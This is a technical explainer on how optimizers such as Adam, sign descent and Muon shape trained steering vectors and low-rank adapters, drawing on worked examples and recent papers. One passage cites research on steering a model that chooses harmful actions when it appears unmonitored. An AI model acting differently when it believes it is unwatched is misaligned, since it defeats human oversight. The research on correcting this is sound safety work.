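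Sign descent is also sensitive to very small entries. If the two zeros in the rotated gradient were 0.001, all four signs would be positive and the step would again be a matrix of ones. Its single active direction would lie halfway between the strong direction and the weak one. Adam's running averages reduce this sensitivity, because a small entry that keeps changing sign averages out to a small step.

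This matters for interpretation because the residual stream can be rotated without changing what the model computes. If a researcher trained the same adapter with sign descent on two rotated copies of one model, the adapters could change different features. Gradient descent and Muon would treat the two copies alike if they trained the whole matrix. (In an adapter, latent rotations add a complication of their own.)

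### When the loss never reaches zero

Language models train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. That probability can approach 1 but never reach it. If a model already ranks the correct token first on every training example, scaling up all its scores lowers the loss further, so the parameters keep growing as training continues. They never reach a final solution that could be compared across optimizers, but their direction can still converge.

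Theorists describe this direction by its margin. On each example, take the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. The margin is the smallest such gap over all the examples, divided by the size of the parameters:

margin(W) = (smallest gap over the training examples) / ‖W‖

The direction with the largest margin depends on the norm in the denominator. Suppose the only example is x = (3, 1) and the model should give it a positive score. The best direction for w is (3, 1) if the norm is Euclidean length and (1, 1) if it is the largest absolute entry, the same two directions as in the regression. The two resulting classifiers can classify a new input differently. For (−1, 2), the first gives a score of −1 and the second a score of 1.

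Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, prove that an optimizer training a linear classifier maximizes the margin measured in the optimizer's own norm. Sign descent and Adam converge to the largest margin relative to the largest absolute entry of the weight matrix W. Steepest descent under the spectral norm (Muon without momentum) converges to the largest margin relative to the spectral norm of W. In their tests on artificial data with five classes of 50 points each, the optimizers favored the margins the theory predicts.

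The proof assumes that some linear classifier gets every training example right, that each step uses the whole dataset, and that the learning rate shrinks to zero while the sum of the learning rates over all steps grows without limit. For Adam, it also sets ε to zero, requires β₁ ≤ β₂ and assumes that no entry of the first gradient is zero. Convergence is slow, since the bound on the remaining gap to the best margin after t steps shrinks roughly like 1/√t for sign descent and 1/t^(1/3) for Adam.

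*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends these results to some multilayer networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. In a simple network without biases, L is the number of layers. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) had already covered steepest descent without momentum in homogeneous networks. Gronich and Vardi add momentum and show that Adam still favors the margin measured by the largest entry, while Muon favors the margin measured by the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix in the network.

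"Favors" is a weaker claim here than in the linear case. The direction of the parameters converges to a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for the largest margin. These are the equations that a best solution would normally satisfy, but in a network with several layers other points can satisfy them too. The theorem also assumes that:

- the task has two classes, and the network's output is a smooth function of its parameters, which rules out the standard ReLU activation;
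- the direction of the parameters converges, with a positive margin;
- the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), but its sum still grows without limit;
- Adam's ε is zero, and no entry of its earliest gradients is zero.

In the experiments, two-layer networks trained on 2,048 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest margin when the size of the weights was measured by the Euclidean norm. Adam and a version of sign descent with momentum reached the largest margins when it was measured by the largest entry, and Muon did when it was measured by the spectral norm. Networks with ReLU activations, which the theorem doesn't cover, showed the same pattern.

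None of these theorems covers an intervention on a frozen language model, because they assume a homogeneous network, which outputs zero when all its parameters are zero. When a steering vector or an adapter is zero, the model still produces the base model's output, so the assumption fails for the intervention even if the base model itself is homogeneous.

### What carries over to a short fine-tuning run

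One of Qu and colleagues' experiments shows what a realistic fine-tuning run looks like. They trained rank-8 adapters on Llama 2-7B for a single pass over 100,000 math examples in batches of 32, or about 3,125 steps. They used Adam with β₂ = 0.999, ε = 10⁻⁸ and no weight decay. The learning rate rose during the first 3% of the steps and then fell along a cosine curve. Most of the theory describes what happens after far more steps, often with the whole dataset in every batch.

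Training text usually violates the assumption that the model can predict every example correctly. If "I would like" continues with "to" in one example and with "a" in another, no model can give both continuations a probability close to 1. The parameters then don't have to grow forever, and the loss may have a single minimum. If it does, the preferences described so far don't affect where a converged run ends.

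A short run may stop long before that, though. Add a second example to the regression, with input (0, 0.1) and target 0.025. Only (0.25, 0.25) now fits both examples. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent's first step from zero goes almost exactly to (0.3, 0.1), its solution to the original problem, and removes 99.98% of the loss. After another 1,000 steps it has only got to about (0.27, 0.19), because the loss is nearly flat along the way. Sign descent goes straight toward (0.25, 0.25). When its loss is as low as gradient descent's was after one step, it is at about (0.246, 0.246). A comparison at matched loss would therefore find two different solutions, even though the problem has only one minimum. (With a target of 0.01 instead of 0.025, the minimum would be at (0.3, 0.1), and gradient descent would get there almost immediately.)

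This is probably the best model of an intervention, because an intervention's loss seems to be nearly flat in many directions and exactly flat in few. As a rule of thumb, gradient descent makes real progress along a direction once the learning rate times the curvature times the number of steps reaches about 1. In the example, that takes about 1,100 steps along the nearly flat direction and one step along the steep one. If a direction is too flat for gradient descent to make real progress before the run ends, the shape of the early steps largely determines where the parameters end up along it.

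Stopping early weakens the margin results more than the single-step results. Fan and colleagues note that the gap between plain gradient descent's margin and its best margin shrinks at a rate of only 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the gap means squaring the number of steps. After 3,125 steps, halving it would take almost ten million steps in total. By contrast, the relative sizes of the steps along strong and weak directions differ between optimizers from the beginning.

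When gradients become much smaller than Adam's stability constant, ε, the denominator in Adam's update is nearly the same for every parameter, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum. In Fan and colleagues' linear experiments, Adam first approached the solution with the largest margin when the weights are measured by their largest absolute entry. After about 10,000 steps, it turned toward the solution with the largest margin under the Euclidean norm. It turned earlier when ε was larger.

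The adapters in the Llama run have about 20 million parameters. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over them would have entries of about 0.0002, which is about 20,000 times ε. So ε should have little effect on most parameters in a short run, though it could still matter for any whose gradients stay almost zero throughout.

**The learning-rate schedule.** Adam's preference for a small largest entry also depends on how quickly the learning rate falls, as Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, reported in November. They study learning rates proportional to a power of t, again with ε at zero. For a homogeneous network with three layers, the results are:

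| Learning rate | What Adam's direction maximizes, in the sense above |
|---|---|
| Falls faster than t^(−0.67) | The margin under the largest entry |
| Falls between t^(−0.67) and t^(−0.17) | The same, if the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries |
| Falls more slowly than t^(−0.17), or stays constant | A Euclidean margin that weights each parameter differently, with weights that depend on the run |

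The last row arises because Adam's running average of squared gradients decays slowly. With β₂ = 0.999, a squared gradient keeps 37% of its weight after 1,000 steps. If the loss falls fast enough, new gradients are tiny compared with what remains of the old ones. Every parameter's average then shrinks at the same rate, so the proportions between them stop changing. Adam then becomes gradient descent with momentum and a fixed step multiplier for each parameter, determined by the early gradients. Gronich and Vardi prove that for deep linear networks no single norm describes the result, because two runs on the same data can converge to different directions if they start from different parameters.

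In three-layer networks trained on 1,024 digit images with five learning-rate schedules, the margin relative to the largest absolute weight was biggest when the learning rate fell fastest and smallest when it was constant or nearly constant. Setting ε to 10⁻⁸ instead of zero made little difference until late in training.

No row of this table covers a cosine schedule that ends after 3,125 steps, because the theorem concerns a loss that goes to zero over unlimited time. The mechanism could still matter in a short run. If gradients are large for the first hundred steps and then drop sharply, those early gradients will affect the step sizes for much of the rest of the run. It would be inaccurate to describe Adam as sign descent in such a run, and Adam might prefer different solutions in two runs with different warmup periods.

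Practical implementations of Muon only approximate UVᵀ. They first divide the gradient by its Euclidean length plus a small constant, 10⁻⁷ by default, then apply a polynomial to the singular values in five rounds to push them toward 1. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved that on linear classifiers with separable data, this version loses its spectral preference and converges to the same direction as gradient descent.

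The reason is similar to the one for Adam's ε. As the gradient vanishes, the constant dominates the denominator, so the polynomial's inputs become very small. The polynomial multiplies very small inputs by 3.4445, so five rounds multiply them by about 485. Every singular value grows by the same factor, which makes the step a multiple of the gradient. Wu and colleagues show, for a simpler polynomial, that the spectral preference can return if the number of rounds grows slowly during training.

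The constant would dominate completely only if the gradient were far smaller than 10⁻⁷/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A short fine-tuning run won't reach gradients that small, so this result doesn't suggest that Muon behaves like gradient descent in practice.

The inexact polynomial affects a short run from the first step. For a gradient with singular values 2 and 1, exact Muon would take equal steps along both directions. With the constant at zero, Wu and colleagues show that five rounds of the usual polynomial give the stronger direction a step only 0.56 to 0.75 times as large as the weaker one's. Very weak directions remain small, since five rounds raise a singular value that is one ten-thousandth of the gradient's length only to about 0.05. Practical Muon therefore roughly equalizes the directions that make up more than a few thousandths of the gradient and leaves the rest small.

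**Small batches.** Sign descent on one example at a time can move a parameter in the opposite direction from sign descent on the whole dataset. If a parameter's gradients on three examples are 3, −1 and −1, their average is positive, so a full-batch step lowers the parameter, while three single-example steps lower it once and raise it twice. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) proves that training on single examples without momentum can lead to a fundamentally different solution from full-batch training. With momentum, small batches reach approximately the same margin as full batches, but more slowly.

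Fine-tuning with Adam uses momentum, but noise between batches also changes its steps. Suppose a parameter's gradient alternates between 1.1 and −0.9. Its average is 0.1 and its typical size is about 1, so Adam moves the parameter by only about a tenth of η per step on average, whereas sign descent on the full dataset would move it by η. A second parameter whose gradient alternates between 1.3 and −0.7 has an average of 0.3, and Adam moves it almost three times as fast as the first. Gradient descent would move it three times as fast. Adam's preference should therefore be closer to gradient descent's than to sign descent's when noise is much larger than the average gradient and about equal for all parameters. When some parameters are much noisier than others, Adam moves the noisy ones less than gradient descent would. The batch size may therefore affect how much switching from gradient descent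 to Adam changes the solution.

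## What would Adam and gradient descent each do to a steering vector?

Researchers usually train steering vectors with Adam. For example, in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) start each vector at zero and train it with Adam on math problems, without weight decay. A brief literature search found no experiment that trained steering vectors with two optimizers and compared the results, so most of the answer has to come from calculation. The calculations below treat Adam as sign descent, which is almost exact on the first step and only approximate afterwards. The measurements at the end are on full fine-tuning and adapters.

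### Why Muon drops out

On a single vector, Muon reduces to normalized gradient descent with momentum, because a one-column matrix has only one singular value, its length, and Muon discards it. If m is the running average of the vector's gradients, each step is

v ← v − η m/‖m‖

When the steps are small and every batch contains the whole dataset, the vector follows nearly the same path as under gradient descent, but at a different speed. With small batches, the length of the average gradient no longer affects how far the vector moves, which limits the influence of a few batches with very large gradients.

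A single steering vector has only one singular value, so Muon has nothing to equalize, and the only contrast left is between Adam and gradient descent. Muon would have up to 32 singular values to equalize if one stacked the vectors for 32 layers into a single matrix.

### Where each optimizer can move the vector

For a small push, adding αv to the activations changes the logits by about αJ(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian for training prompt x. The gradient for v on that prompt is then

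g = αJ(x)ᵀr

Here r has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, the model's probability for that token minus the target (1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest). Suppose that J(x) keeps the value it has in the unsteered model, and that some direction v₀ has no effect on any training prompt, so that J(x)v₀ = 0 for every x. Then

g·v₀ = α r·(J(x)v₀) = 0

Every gradient is perpendicular to v₀, whatever r is. Gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of these gradients, so the trained vector stays in the space they span and has no component along v₀. Momentum doesn't change this, since an average of gradients lies in the same space.

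Sign descent can add a component along v₀ to the steering vector, as it did along the free direction in the two-parameter regression. That component has no effect on the training prompts, but it may change the model's behavior on others.

The result for gradient descent depends on starting at zero. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) start v at random values and train the strength α together with it. Gradient descent would never remove the starting vector's component along v₀, so two runs with different seeds could end at different vectors even with the same optimizer. In a real model, J(x) also changes as v grows, so gradient descent can add some of v₀ to v over a long run.

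### An example with two features

Suppose a layer has four coordinates and the loss always falls fastest along (8, 1, 1, 1). Feature A is the first coordinate. Feature B is spread equally over the other three, so its unit vector is (0, 1, 1, 1)/√3. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives a multiple of (8, 1, 1, 1) and sign descent a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1).

| | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
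|---|---|---|
| Cosine with feature A | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Cosine with feature B | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Amount of A when both lower the loss by 1 | 0.119 | 0.091 |
| Amount of B when both lower the loss by 1 | 0.026 | 0.157 |

Someone who took the trained vector to be the model's own representation of the trained behavior would pick feature A from the first vector and feature B from the second. The last two rows compare the vectors at matched loss, where the sign-descent vector contains about three-quarters as much of A and six times as much of B as the other vector. On a new prompt where the output depends only on B, the sign-descent vector would have six times the effect.

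In this example, moving along feature B lowers the loss, but moving the same distance along feature A lowers it 4.6 times as much. Gradient descent uses A and B in that ratio, 4.6 to 1. Sign descent uses 1.7 times as much B as A, only because B occupies three coordinates and A occupies one.

The excess can be separated out by splitting the sign-descent direction into a part along (8, 1, 1, 1) and a part perpendicular to it:

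(1, 1, 1, 1) = (1.31, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16) + (−0.31, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84)

The perpendicular part doesn't affect the training loss, but it makes up 55% of the vector's squared length and is nearly all feature B.

### How far apart the two directions can be

The cosine between a gradient g with d entries and its signs measures how much the first steps of the two optimizers differ. Multiplying each entry by its own sign gives its absolute value, and a vector of d plus or minus ones has length √d, so

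cos(g, sign(g)) = (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) / (√d ‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length. The cosine is 1 when all entries have the same size, and it falls as a few entries come to dominate. For (8, 1, 1, 1) it is 11/(2 × 8.19), or 0.67.

| Gradient with 4,096 entries | Cosine with its signs |
|---|---|
| All entries the same size | 1 |
| Entries drawn from a Gaussian distribution | about 0.80 |
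| One entry of 100, the rest 1 | 0.55 |
| One entry of 1,000, the rest 1 | 0.08 |

In the last case, gradient descent puts almost the whole vector on one coordinate. Sign descent gives all 4,096 coordinates equal weight, so the cosine between the two vectors is only about 1/64, or 0.016. Some models have a few residual-stream coordinates with far larger activations than the rest, but a large activation doesn't imply a large gradient. Anyone with the model and the training data can compute this cosine from a single batch before training.

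In the Gaussian case, taking signs changes the mix of features less than the cosine of 0.80 suggests. Suppose the gradient mixes two unrelated features in a ratio of 8 to 1, and each feature's entries are scattered over all 4,096 coordinates like Gaussian noise. Taking signs then multiplies the gradient's cosine with each feature by about 0.80 (a standard property of Gaussian variables). The cosines fall from 0.99 and 0.12 to 0.79 and 0.10, so their ratio stays at about 8 to 1.

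In this case, sign descent adds a perpendicular part about three-quarters as long as the useful part, spread thinly over thousands of directions. It resembles the random orthogonal vectors that Venkatesh and Kurapath added to their steering vectors. Those additions barely moved the trait scores but did change the logits. So two steering vectors can have a cosine of 0.80 and still use the same main features in the same proportions.

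The four-coordinate example behaved differently because feature A sits on a single coordinate. If features in real models are mostly spread over many coordinates, switching from gradient descent to Adam should mainly add noise to a steering vector. If a few coordinates dominate the gradient, the switch could change which features the vector uses.

### What narrows the gap

**Noise and changing gradients.** The example assumes a gradient that never changes direction. Noise between batches brings Adam closer to gradient descent if it is large and about equal for all parameters. Suppose that batches add noise with a standard deviation of 20 to every entry of (8, 1, 1, 1). Adam's average steps are then roughly proportional to

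8/√(8² + 20²) and 1/√(1² + 20²)

The ratio between them is 7.4 to 1, close to gradient descent's 8 to 1, and the resulting vector has cosines of 0.97 with A and 0.23 with B. But if the noise in each entry is 20 times the size of that entry, all four coordinates get equal average steps, and Adam finds the same direction as sign descent but more slowly.

Sinii and colleagues average each gradient over 128 prompts, with 16 generated answers per prompt. This reduces the noise, so Adam should behave more like sign descent than it would with small batches.

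The gradient also changes direction as the model fits the data. Once a coordinate of v passes its best value, its gradient changes sign and Adam's running average of that gradient shrinks toward zero. Coordinates that have reached their best values stop moving while others continue, so the final vector's entries can differ in size even if the first step's entries were equal.

**Limits on length.** Keeping the vector short can remove the difference between optimizers or preserve it, depending on how the training code does it. Suppose that g stays fixed, and add the penalty ½λ‖v‖² to the loss. The loss then has a single minimum, at v = −g/λ, and both optimizers reach it if their steps shrink suitably. AdamW also shrinks v, but it does so outside the gradient. Under sign descent with this kind of weight decay, v stops changing when the decay balances the step:

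v = −sign(g)/λ

So weight decay in AdamW keeps the preference for equal entries, while a penalty in the loss removes it.

The same distinction applies to a vector of fixed length R. Rescaling v to length R after every sign-descent step leaves it pointing along −sign(g). If the code instead defines v as Rw/‖w‖ and trains w, the gradient for w is zero only when v is parallel to g. Both optimizers then move toward the vector that lowers the loss most at that length.

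Training on more examples, with varied prompts, leaves fewer directions that have no effect on any of them, so sign descent has fewer directions in which it can add something the loss doesn't measure. Training on one example leaves the most. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors trained on one prompt each for a model that chooses harmful actions when it appears to be unmonitored. Adding the best vector changed the model's choice on 93.4% of the test prompts where the model normally behaved well, but how well the vectors worked depended on the training prompt. If the choice of prompt matters this much, the choice of optimizer could plausibly matter too.

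Training on many examples seems to narrow the range of vectors that work. Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at two middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter math model, constraining them to be orthogonal to the original ones, and neither performed as well as the original. The search that found more than 800 orthogonal code-writing vectors used only a single prompt, but the tasks and models also differed, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference.

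If the remaining directions all affect the training loss at least slightly, the linear approximation has a single minimum, so Adam and gradient descent would reach the same vector if both converged. If training stops before then, the distance between their vectors depends on how lopsided the early gradients were.

### Measured comparisons

Studies of trained steering vectors have mostly varied things other than the optimizer. Yang and colleagues trained interventions for 500 concepts, with up to 72 pairs of contrasting responses for each. They varied the method, the strength, the amount of data and which examples they sampled, but did not compare optimizers.

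Bao and colleagues analyze the size of Adam's steps when it trains steering vectors, but not their direction. Adam moves every entry by about η regardless of the gradient's size, so a step on a vector of width d is about η√d long. Bao and colleagues recommend scaling the learning rate for v in proportion to 1/√d and the learning rate for α in proportion to √d as models get wider. Their theory holds for very wide models and assumes that Adam's rescaled gradients keep a constant typical size.

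*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for training all the weights of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on between 1 and 16 labeled images per class. SGD was more accurate than Adam at every number of images tested and on all three versions of CLIP tested. On one version, with 16 images per class, average accuracy over 11 datasets was 79.1% with SGD and 35.0% with Adam.

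A gap in accuracy doesn't establish that two optimizers favor different directions, because a difference in step length can also produce it. Here step length seems to have been the main cause. With one image per class, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as long as SGD's, depending on the dataset, and Adam's accuracy collapsed. When they lowered Adam's learning rate so that the first steps had equal length, its average accuracy rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above SGD's 74.9%. (These averages cover six datasets and five amounts of training data.)

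A comparison on steering vectors could go wrong in the same way. At the same learning rate η, Adam's first step on a vector of width 4,096 has length 64η, while gradient descent's has length η‖g‖, where g is the gradient. If ‖g‖ is 0.5, Adam moves the vector 128 times as far. Researchers would need to tune the learning rates separately and compare vectors at matched loss, and preferably matched length.

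**An adapter that learns a steering vector.** *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest measurement. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes text unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on that text acquires the trait anyway. In this experiment, the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to love cats, and it wrote sequences of numbers. The student was the same model without the prompt, with a rank-8 adapter trained on 10,000 of these sequences. The trained student named the cat as its favorite animal in 67.7% of its answers, compared with 2.0% for the original model.

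Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector accounts for much of this. They computed the vector by averaging the shift that the cat prompt caused in the teacher's activations, and the student's activations shifted in a similar direction during training. Adding the vector to the original model lowered its loss on the number sequences, closing about 32% of the gap between having no cat prompt and having one. A steering vector could therefore fit part of this training data directly, though the researchers trained an adapter.

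When they varied the optimizer, the student picked up the preference for cats with Adam but not with plain SGD. The result held when they adjusted the learning rates so that both runs ended with similar training losses, so slower fitting doesn't explain it. They traced SGD's failure to a small share of the adapter's parameters, whose gradients were so large that they dominated the updates.

In one test, they set the 10% of parameters with the largest gradients to zero, froze them, and trained the rest with a single shared step size, as plain SGD does. The student still acquired the preference, so most of Adam's rescaling seems to have been unnecessary once those parameters were frozen. This agrees with the calculation for steering vectors, in which gradient descent and sign descent differ most when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

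The agreement is limited because the large gradients were in the adapter's matrices, not the residual stream. Blank and colleagues measured the residual-stream gradient at one token near the start of the model's reply. A steering vector added only at that token would receive exactly this gradient on its first step. Compared with ordinary number sequences, the teacher's sequences pushed the activations slightly but consistently toward the teacher's vector. Gradient descent on a steering vector would therefore start with a small component in that direction. Adam could start with a larger or smaller one, depending on how the gradient is spread over the coordinates. The researchers say they lack a principled explanation for why adaptive step sizes are necessary.

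Transmitting traits may not require Adam. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, got SGD to do it after tuning its settings, according to Blank and colleagues, who could not reproduce the result. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is sensitive to the adapter's rank and the system prompt. A student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves named wolves in 20.8% of its answers with a rank-8 adapter and in 50.4% with a rank-32 one. Changing the system prompt between training and testing usually removed most of the effect. SGD's failure in one setup could therefore come from its learning rate or the adapter's rank, even at matched loss.

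## How does the optimizer shape a low-rank adapter?

Training an adapter adjusts two factors, B and A, but the model only uses their product, BA. The optimizer can therefore influence an adapter in two ways that it can't influence a steering vector. First, Adam's steps depend on how the factors are rotated, so it can reach different products from two starting points that define exactly the same model. This mostly adds arbitrary variation between runs. Second, at rank 2 or more, the optimizer affects how evenly BA spreads its effect over several directions. This influence is more systematic, but the spread also depends on the data and on when training stops.

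### Why rotating the factors changes Adam's result

In symbols, a latent rotation replaces B with BQ and A with QᵀA, where Q is an r-by-r rotation matrix:

(BQ)(QᵀA) = BA

Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring before a rotation gives a different result from squaring after it. For example, squaring the entries of (1, 0) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), while rotating first gives (0.5, 0.5). So when the adapter's factors rotate, Adam's step doesn't rotate with them.

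The first step of a standard LoRA run shows the consequence. Let G be the loss gradient for the whole frozen matrix W. B starts at zero, so only B moves, and its gradient is GAᵀ. After one step, gradient descent and Adam (which is sign descent on its first step) give

gradient descent: BA = −ηGAᵀA

Adam: BA = −η sign(GAᵀ)A

If we start from QᵀA instead of A, the product under gradient descent becomes −ηGAᵀQQᵀA, and the two rotations cancel. Under Adam it becomes −η sign(GAᵀQ)QᵀA, and the rotations don't cancel because the sign function separates Q from Qᵀ.

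Suppose a layer has one output and two inputs, which measure how formal a prompt is and how French it is. A rank-2 adapter starts with B at zero and A as the identity matrix. The loss falls three times as fast when the adapter responds to formality as when it responds to French, so G = (−3, −1). A second copy of the adapter starts with A turned by a 45-degree latent rotation. The table shows how strongly BA responds to each input after one step, in multiples of η.

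| Start | Gradient descent | Muon | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the identity | (3, 1) | (0.95, 0.32) | (1, 1) |
| A is rotated by 45 degrees | (3, 1) | (0.95, 0.32) | (1.41, 0) |

Two Adam adapters were trained on the same data, starting from copies of the same model. One responds equally to formality and French, while the other responds only to formality. On an informal French prompt, only the first would change the output.

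### Which optimizers ignore the rotation

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives an exact criterion. Let G now be the gradient of one factor, arranged so that a latent rotation turns it into GQ. An update rule Φ ignores the rotation if the update turns in the same way, so that Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q. For rules that use only the current gradient, this holds exactly when

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

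for some matrix-valued function H. The entries of GGᵀ are dot products between the rows of G, and rotating all the rows together leaves their dot products alone. So the rule may rescale and mix the gradient's rows, but only in ways that depend on those dot products. For gradient descent, H is −η times the identity. For Muon without momentum, H is −η(GGᵀ)^(−1/2).

A rule that applies the same function φ to every entry can pass only if φ is linear. Rotating the row (x, 0) by an angle θ gives a first entry of x cos θ. A rule that passes must therefore satisfy

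φ(x cos θ) = φ(x) cos θ

for every x and θ, which forces φ(x) to be proportional to x. The sign function fails. For x = 3 and an angle of 45 degrees, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.71.

An optimizer that is steepest descent under some norm passes if rotation doesn't change that norm. Rotation preserves Euclidean length and the spectral norm, but not the largest entry, which falls from 1 to 0.71 when (1, 0) is rotated by 45 degrees. Singh also proves that gradient descent and Muon still pass with momentum, and that Muon still passes when it uses the usual approximation to UVᵀ.

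### Training two copies of the same adapter

To test this, Singh trains pairs of copies that initially compute the same function and differ only by a random latent rotation. Both copies are trained on the same data in the same order with the same optimizer. If the rotation doesn't affect the optimizer, the two copies should keep computing the same function.

Rounding errors can also make two runs diverge, because training can amplify tiny differences. Singh therefore trains a control pair without the rotation, adding noise of about 10⁻⁷ to one copy's starting weights. The rotation matters only if it makes two copies diverge more than this noise does.

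For LoRA, Singh trained rank-8 adapters on two small tasks, modular addition and predicting the next character of a text. The measure is the size of the difference between the two products BA, divided by their average size. On this scale, two unrelated products of equal size are about 1.4 apart. The results on text were:

| What differs between the two copies | After step 1 | After training |
|---|---|---|
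| Adam, latent rotation | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Adam, noise of 10⁻⁷ in A | 0.000003 | 0.000002 |
| Adam, a different random A | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Gradient descent, latent rotation | less than 10⁻¹⁵ | less than 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Muon, latent rotation | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

The rotated copies trained with Adam ended about 140,000 times as far apart as the noisy copies, so rounding can't explain the gap. The copies trained with gradient descent or Muon agreed to within rounding error at the first step and remained close.

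We can learn little about the task from the size of Adam's first split, because if A is random, the rank alone determines the typical distance after one step. This distance is about 0.80 at rank 8, very close to what Singh measured on both tasks, and approaches 0.85 as the rank grows. The distance after training is more informative, because later steps can undo part of the split. It fell to 0.28 on text and rose to 0.97 on modular addition, which correspond to cosines of about 0.96 and 0.5 between products of equal size.

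The two copies' losses on held-out text differed by at most 0.0008 nats, so the adapters fit about equally well. Averaging the adapters' products gave a model whose loss was less than 0.00001 nats above the average of their two losses. This suggests the adapters differ mostly along directions in which the loss is almost flat. Those directions could still matter on other kinds of text, which Singh did not test.

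A different random A had a much larger effect than a rotation, leaving the products nearly unrelated. Gradient descent also depends on A, because its first step, −ηGAᵀA, keeps only the part of G that lies in the few directions spanned by A's rows, and those directions differ from one random A to another. Optimizer comparisons on adapters should therefore start every run from the same A. Otherwise, the difference between two random starts could easily hide the difference between two optimizers.

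On modular addition, Muon's rotated copies again agreed at the first step but ended 0.84 apart, probably because of amplified rounding error. Singh flags these runs because the adapters performed worse than the frozen model alone. Singh ran a similar test on whole transformers, where the query and key matrices of each attention head can rotate together without changing the head's attention scores. Muon's rotated copies ended 0.85 apart and its noisy copies 0.87 apart, so the rotation added no divergence beyond what numerical instability caused. With Adam, the noisy copies stayed within 0.00002 of each other, while the rotated copies ended 0.77 apart.

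### Does Adam also prefer a different kind of matrix?

Paired copies show that Adam's solution depends on an arbitrary rotation, but not whether it differs from gradient descent's in a consistent way. Singh tested this on matrix sensing, a problem with a known answer. The task is to reconstruct a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random weighted sums of its 1,600 entries. Infinitely many matrices fit those sums exactly, and many have a much higher rank. The model is a product of two 40-by-40 factors, so it can have any rank up to 40. Both factors start near zero.

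Singh ran nine optimizers until each fit the data almost exactly. Four are unaffected by latent rotations, namely gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and scalar-Adam, a version of Adam with one step size for all parameters. The other five, including Adam, rescale entries individually or take their signs. Recovery error is the distance to the hidden matrix divided by that matrix's size. Effective rank measures how many directions a matrix uses. Like stable rank, it equals r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, but it gives more weight to small singular values.

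| Optimizer | Ignores latent rotation | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.00 | 3.0 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.20 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.29 | 7.0 |
| Lion | no | 0.42 | 10.6 |
| Signum (sign descent with momentum) | no | 0.45 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.53 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.54 | 10.7 |
| Adam | no | 0.57 | 14.4 |

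The two groups don't overlap here, but the ranking overstates how well some methods would do in practice, because Singh chose each optimizer's learning rate by how well it recovered the hidden matrix, which requires knowing that matrix. Muon's error was close to zero at two learning rates and 0.75 or more at two smaller ones. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at every rate tested, so the choice of learning rate doesn't explain its poor recovery.

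An optimizer doesn't have to be unaffected by latent rotations to find the hidden matrix, and being unaffected doesn't guarantee that it will. On larger problems with twice as many training steps, signum, which rotations do affect, recovered the matrix almost perfectly, while Shampoo, which they don't, did worse than Adam at four of five sizes. Singh also built an optimizer that is unaffected by rotations, and it still had an error of 0.61.

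A latent rotation of a random start affects which features one Adam run picks up, but it can't make Adam favor particular features across many runs. In a separate experiment, Singh took 12 sensing problems and started Adam from four latent rotations of each. The fitted matrix changed by about a third of its size, although all the fits agreed almost exactly on the training measurements. But the average recovery error stayed at about 0.54 with or without a rotation. The starting factors are random, so rotating them gives another equally typical random start, and no rotation can be better for Adam on average. The same holds for an adapter whose A starts with random Gaussian entries.

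**Interpolating between Adam and one shared step size.** To find out what does cause the difference, Singh changed only the denominator in Adam's update. In Adam this is √ŝ, which differs between parameters. In scalar-Adam it is one number, s̄, which pools the gradient sizes of both factors. The interpolation uses

(√ŝ)ᵖ × s̄^(1−p)

apart from the small constant ε. At p = 1 this is Adam, and at p = 0 it is scalar-Adam. As p fell from 1 to 0, recovery error fell from 0.57 to 0.46, 0.35, 0.26 and 0.20, and effective rank fell from 14.5 to 5.4. The momentum and the rest of the update stayed the same, so the separate step sizes account for the change.

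The reason is that gradient descent from a small start grows each singular direction at a rate proportional to its current size. The strongest directions pull ahead and fit first, and the weak ones may never grow much. Adam's separate step sizes give parameters with small gradients relatively large steps, which weakens this ordering. Scalar-Adam restores it, because dividing the whole gradient by one number changes the length of a step but not its direction. (It also gives up most of Adam's speed and needs about eight times as many steps.)

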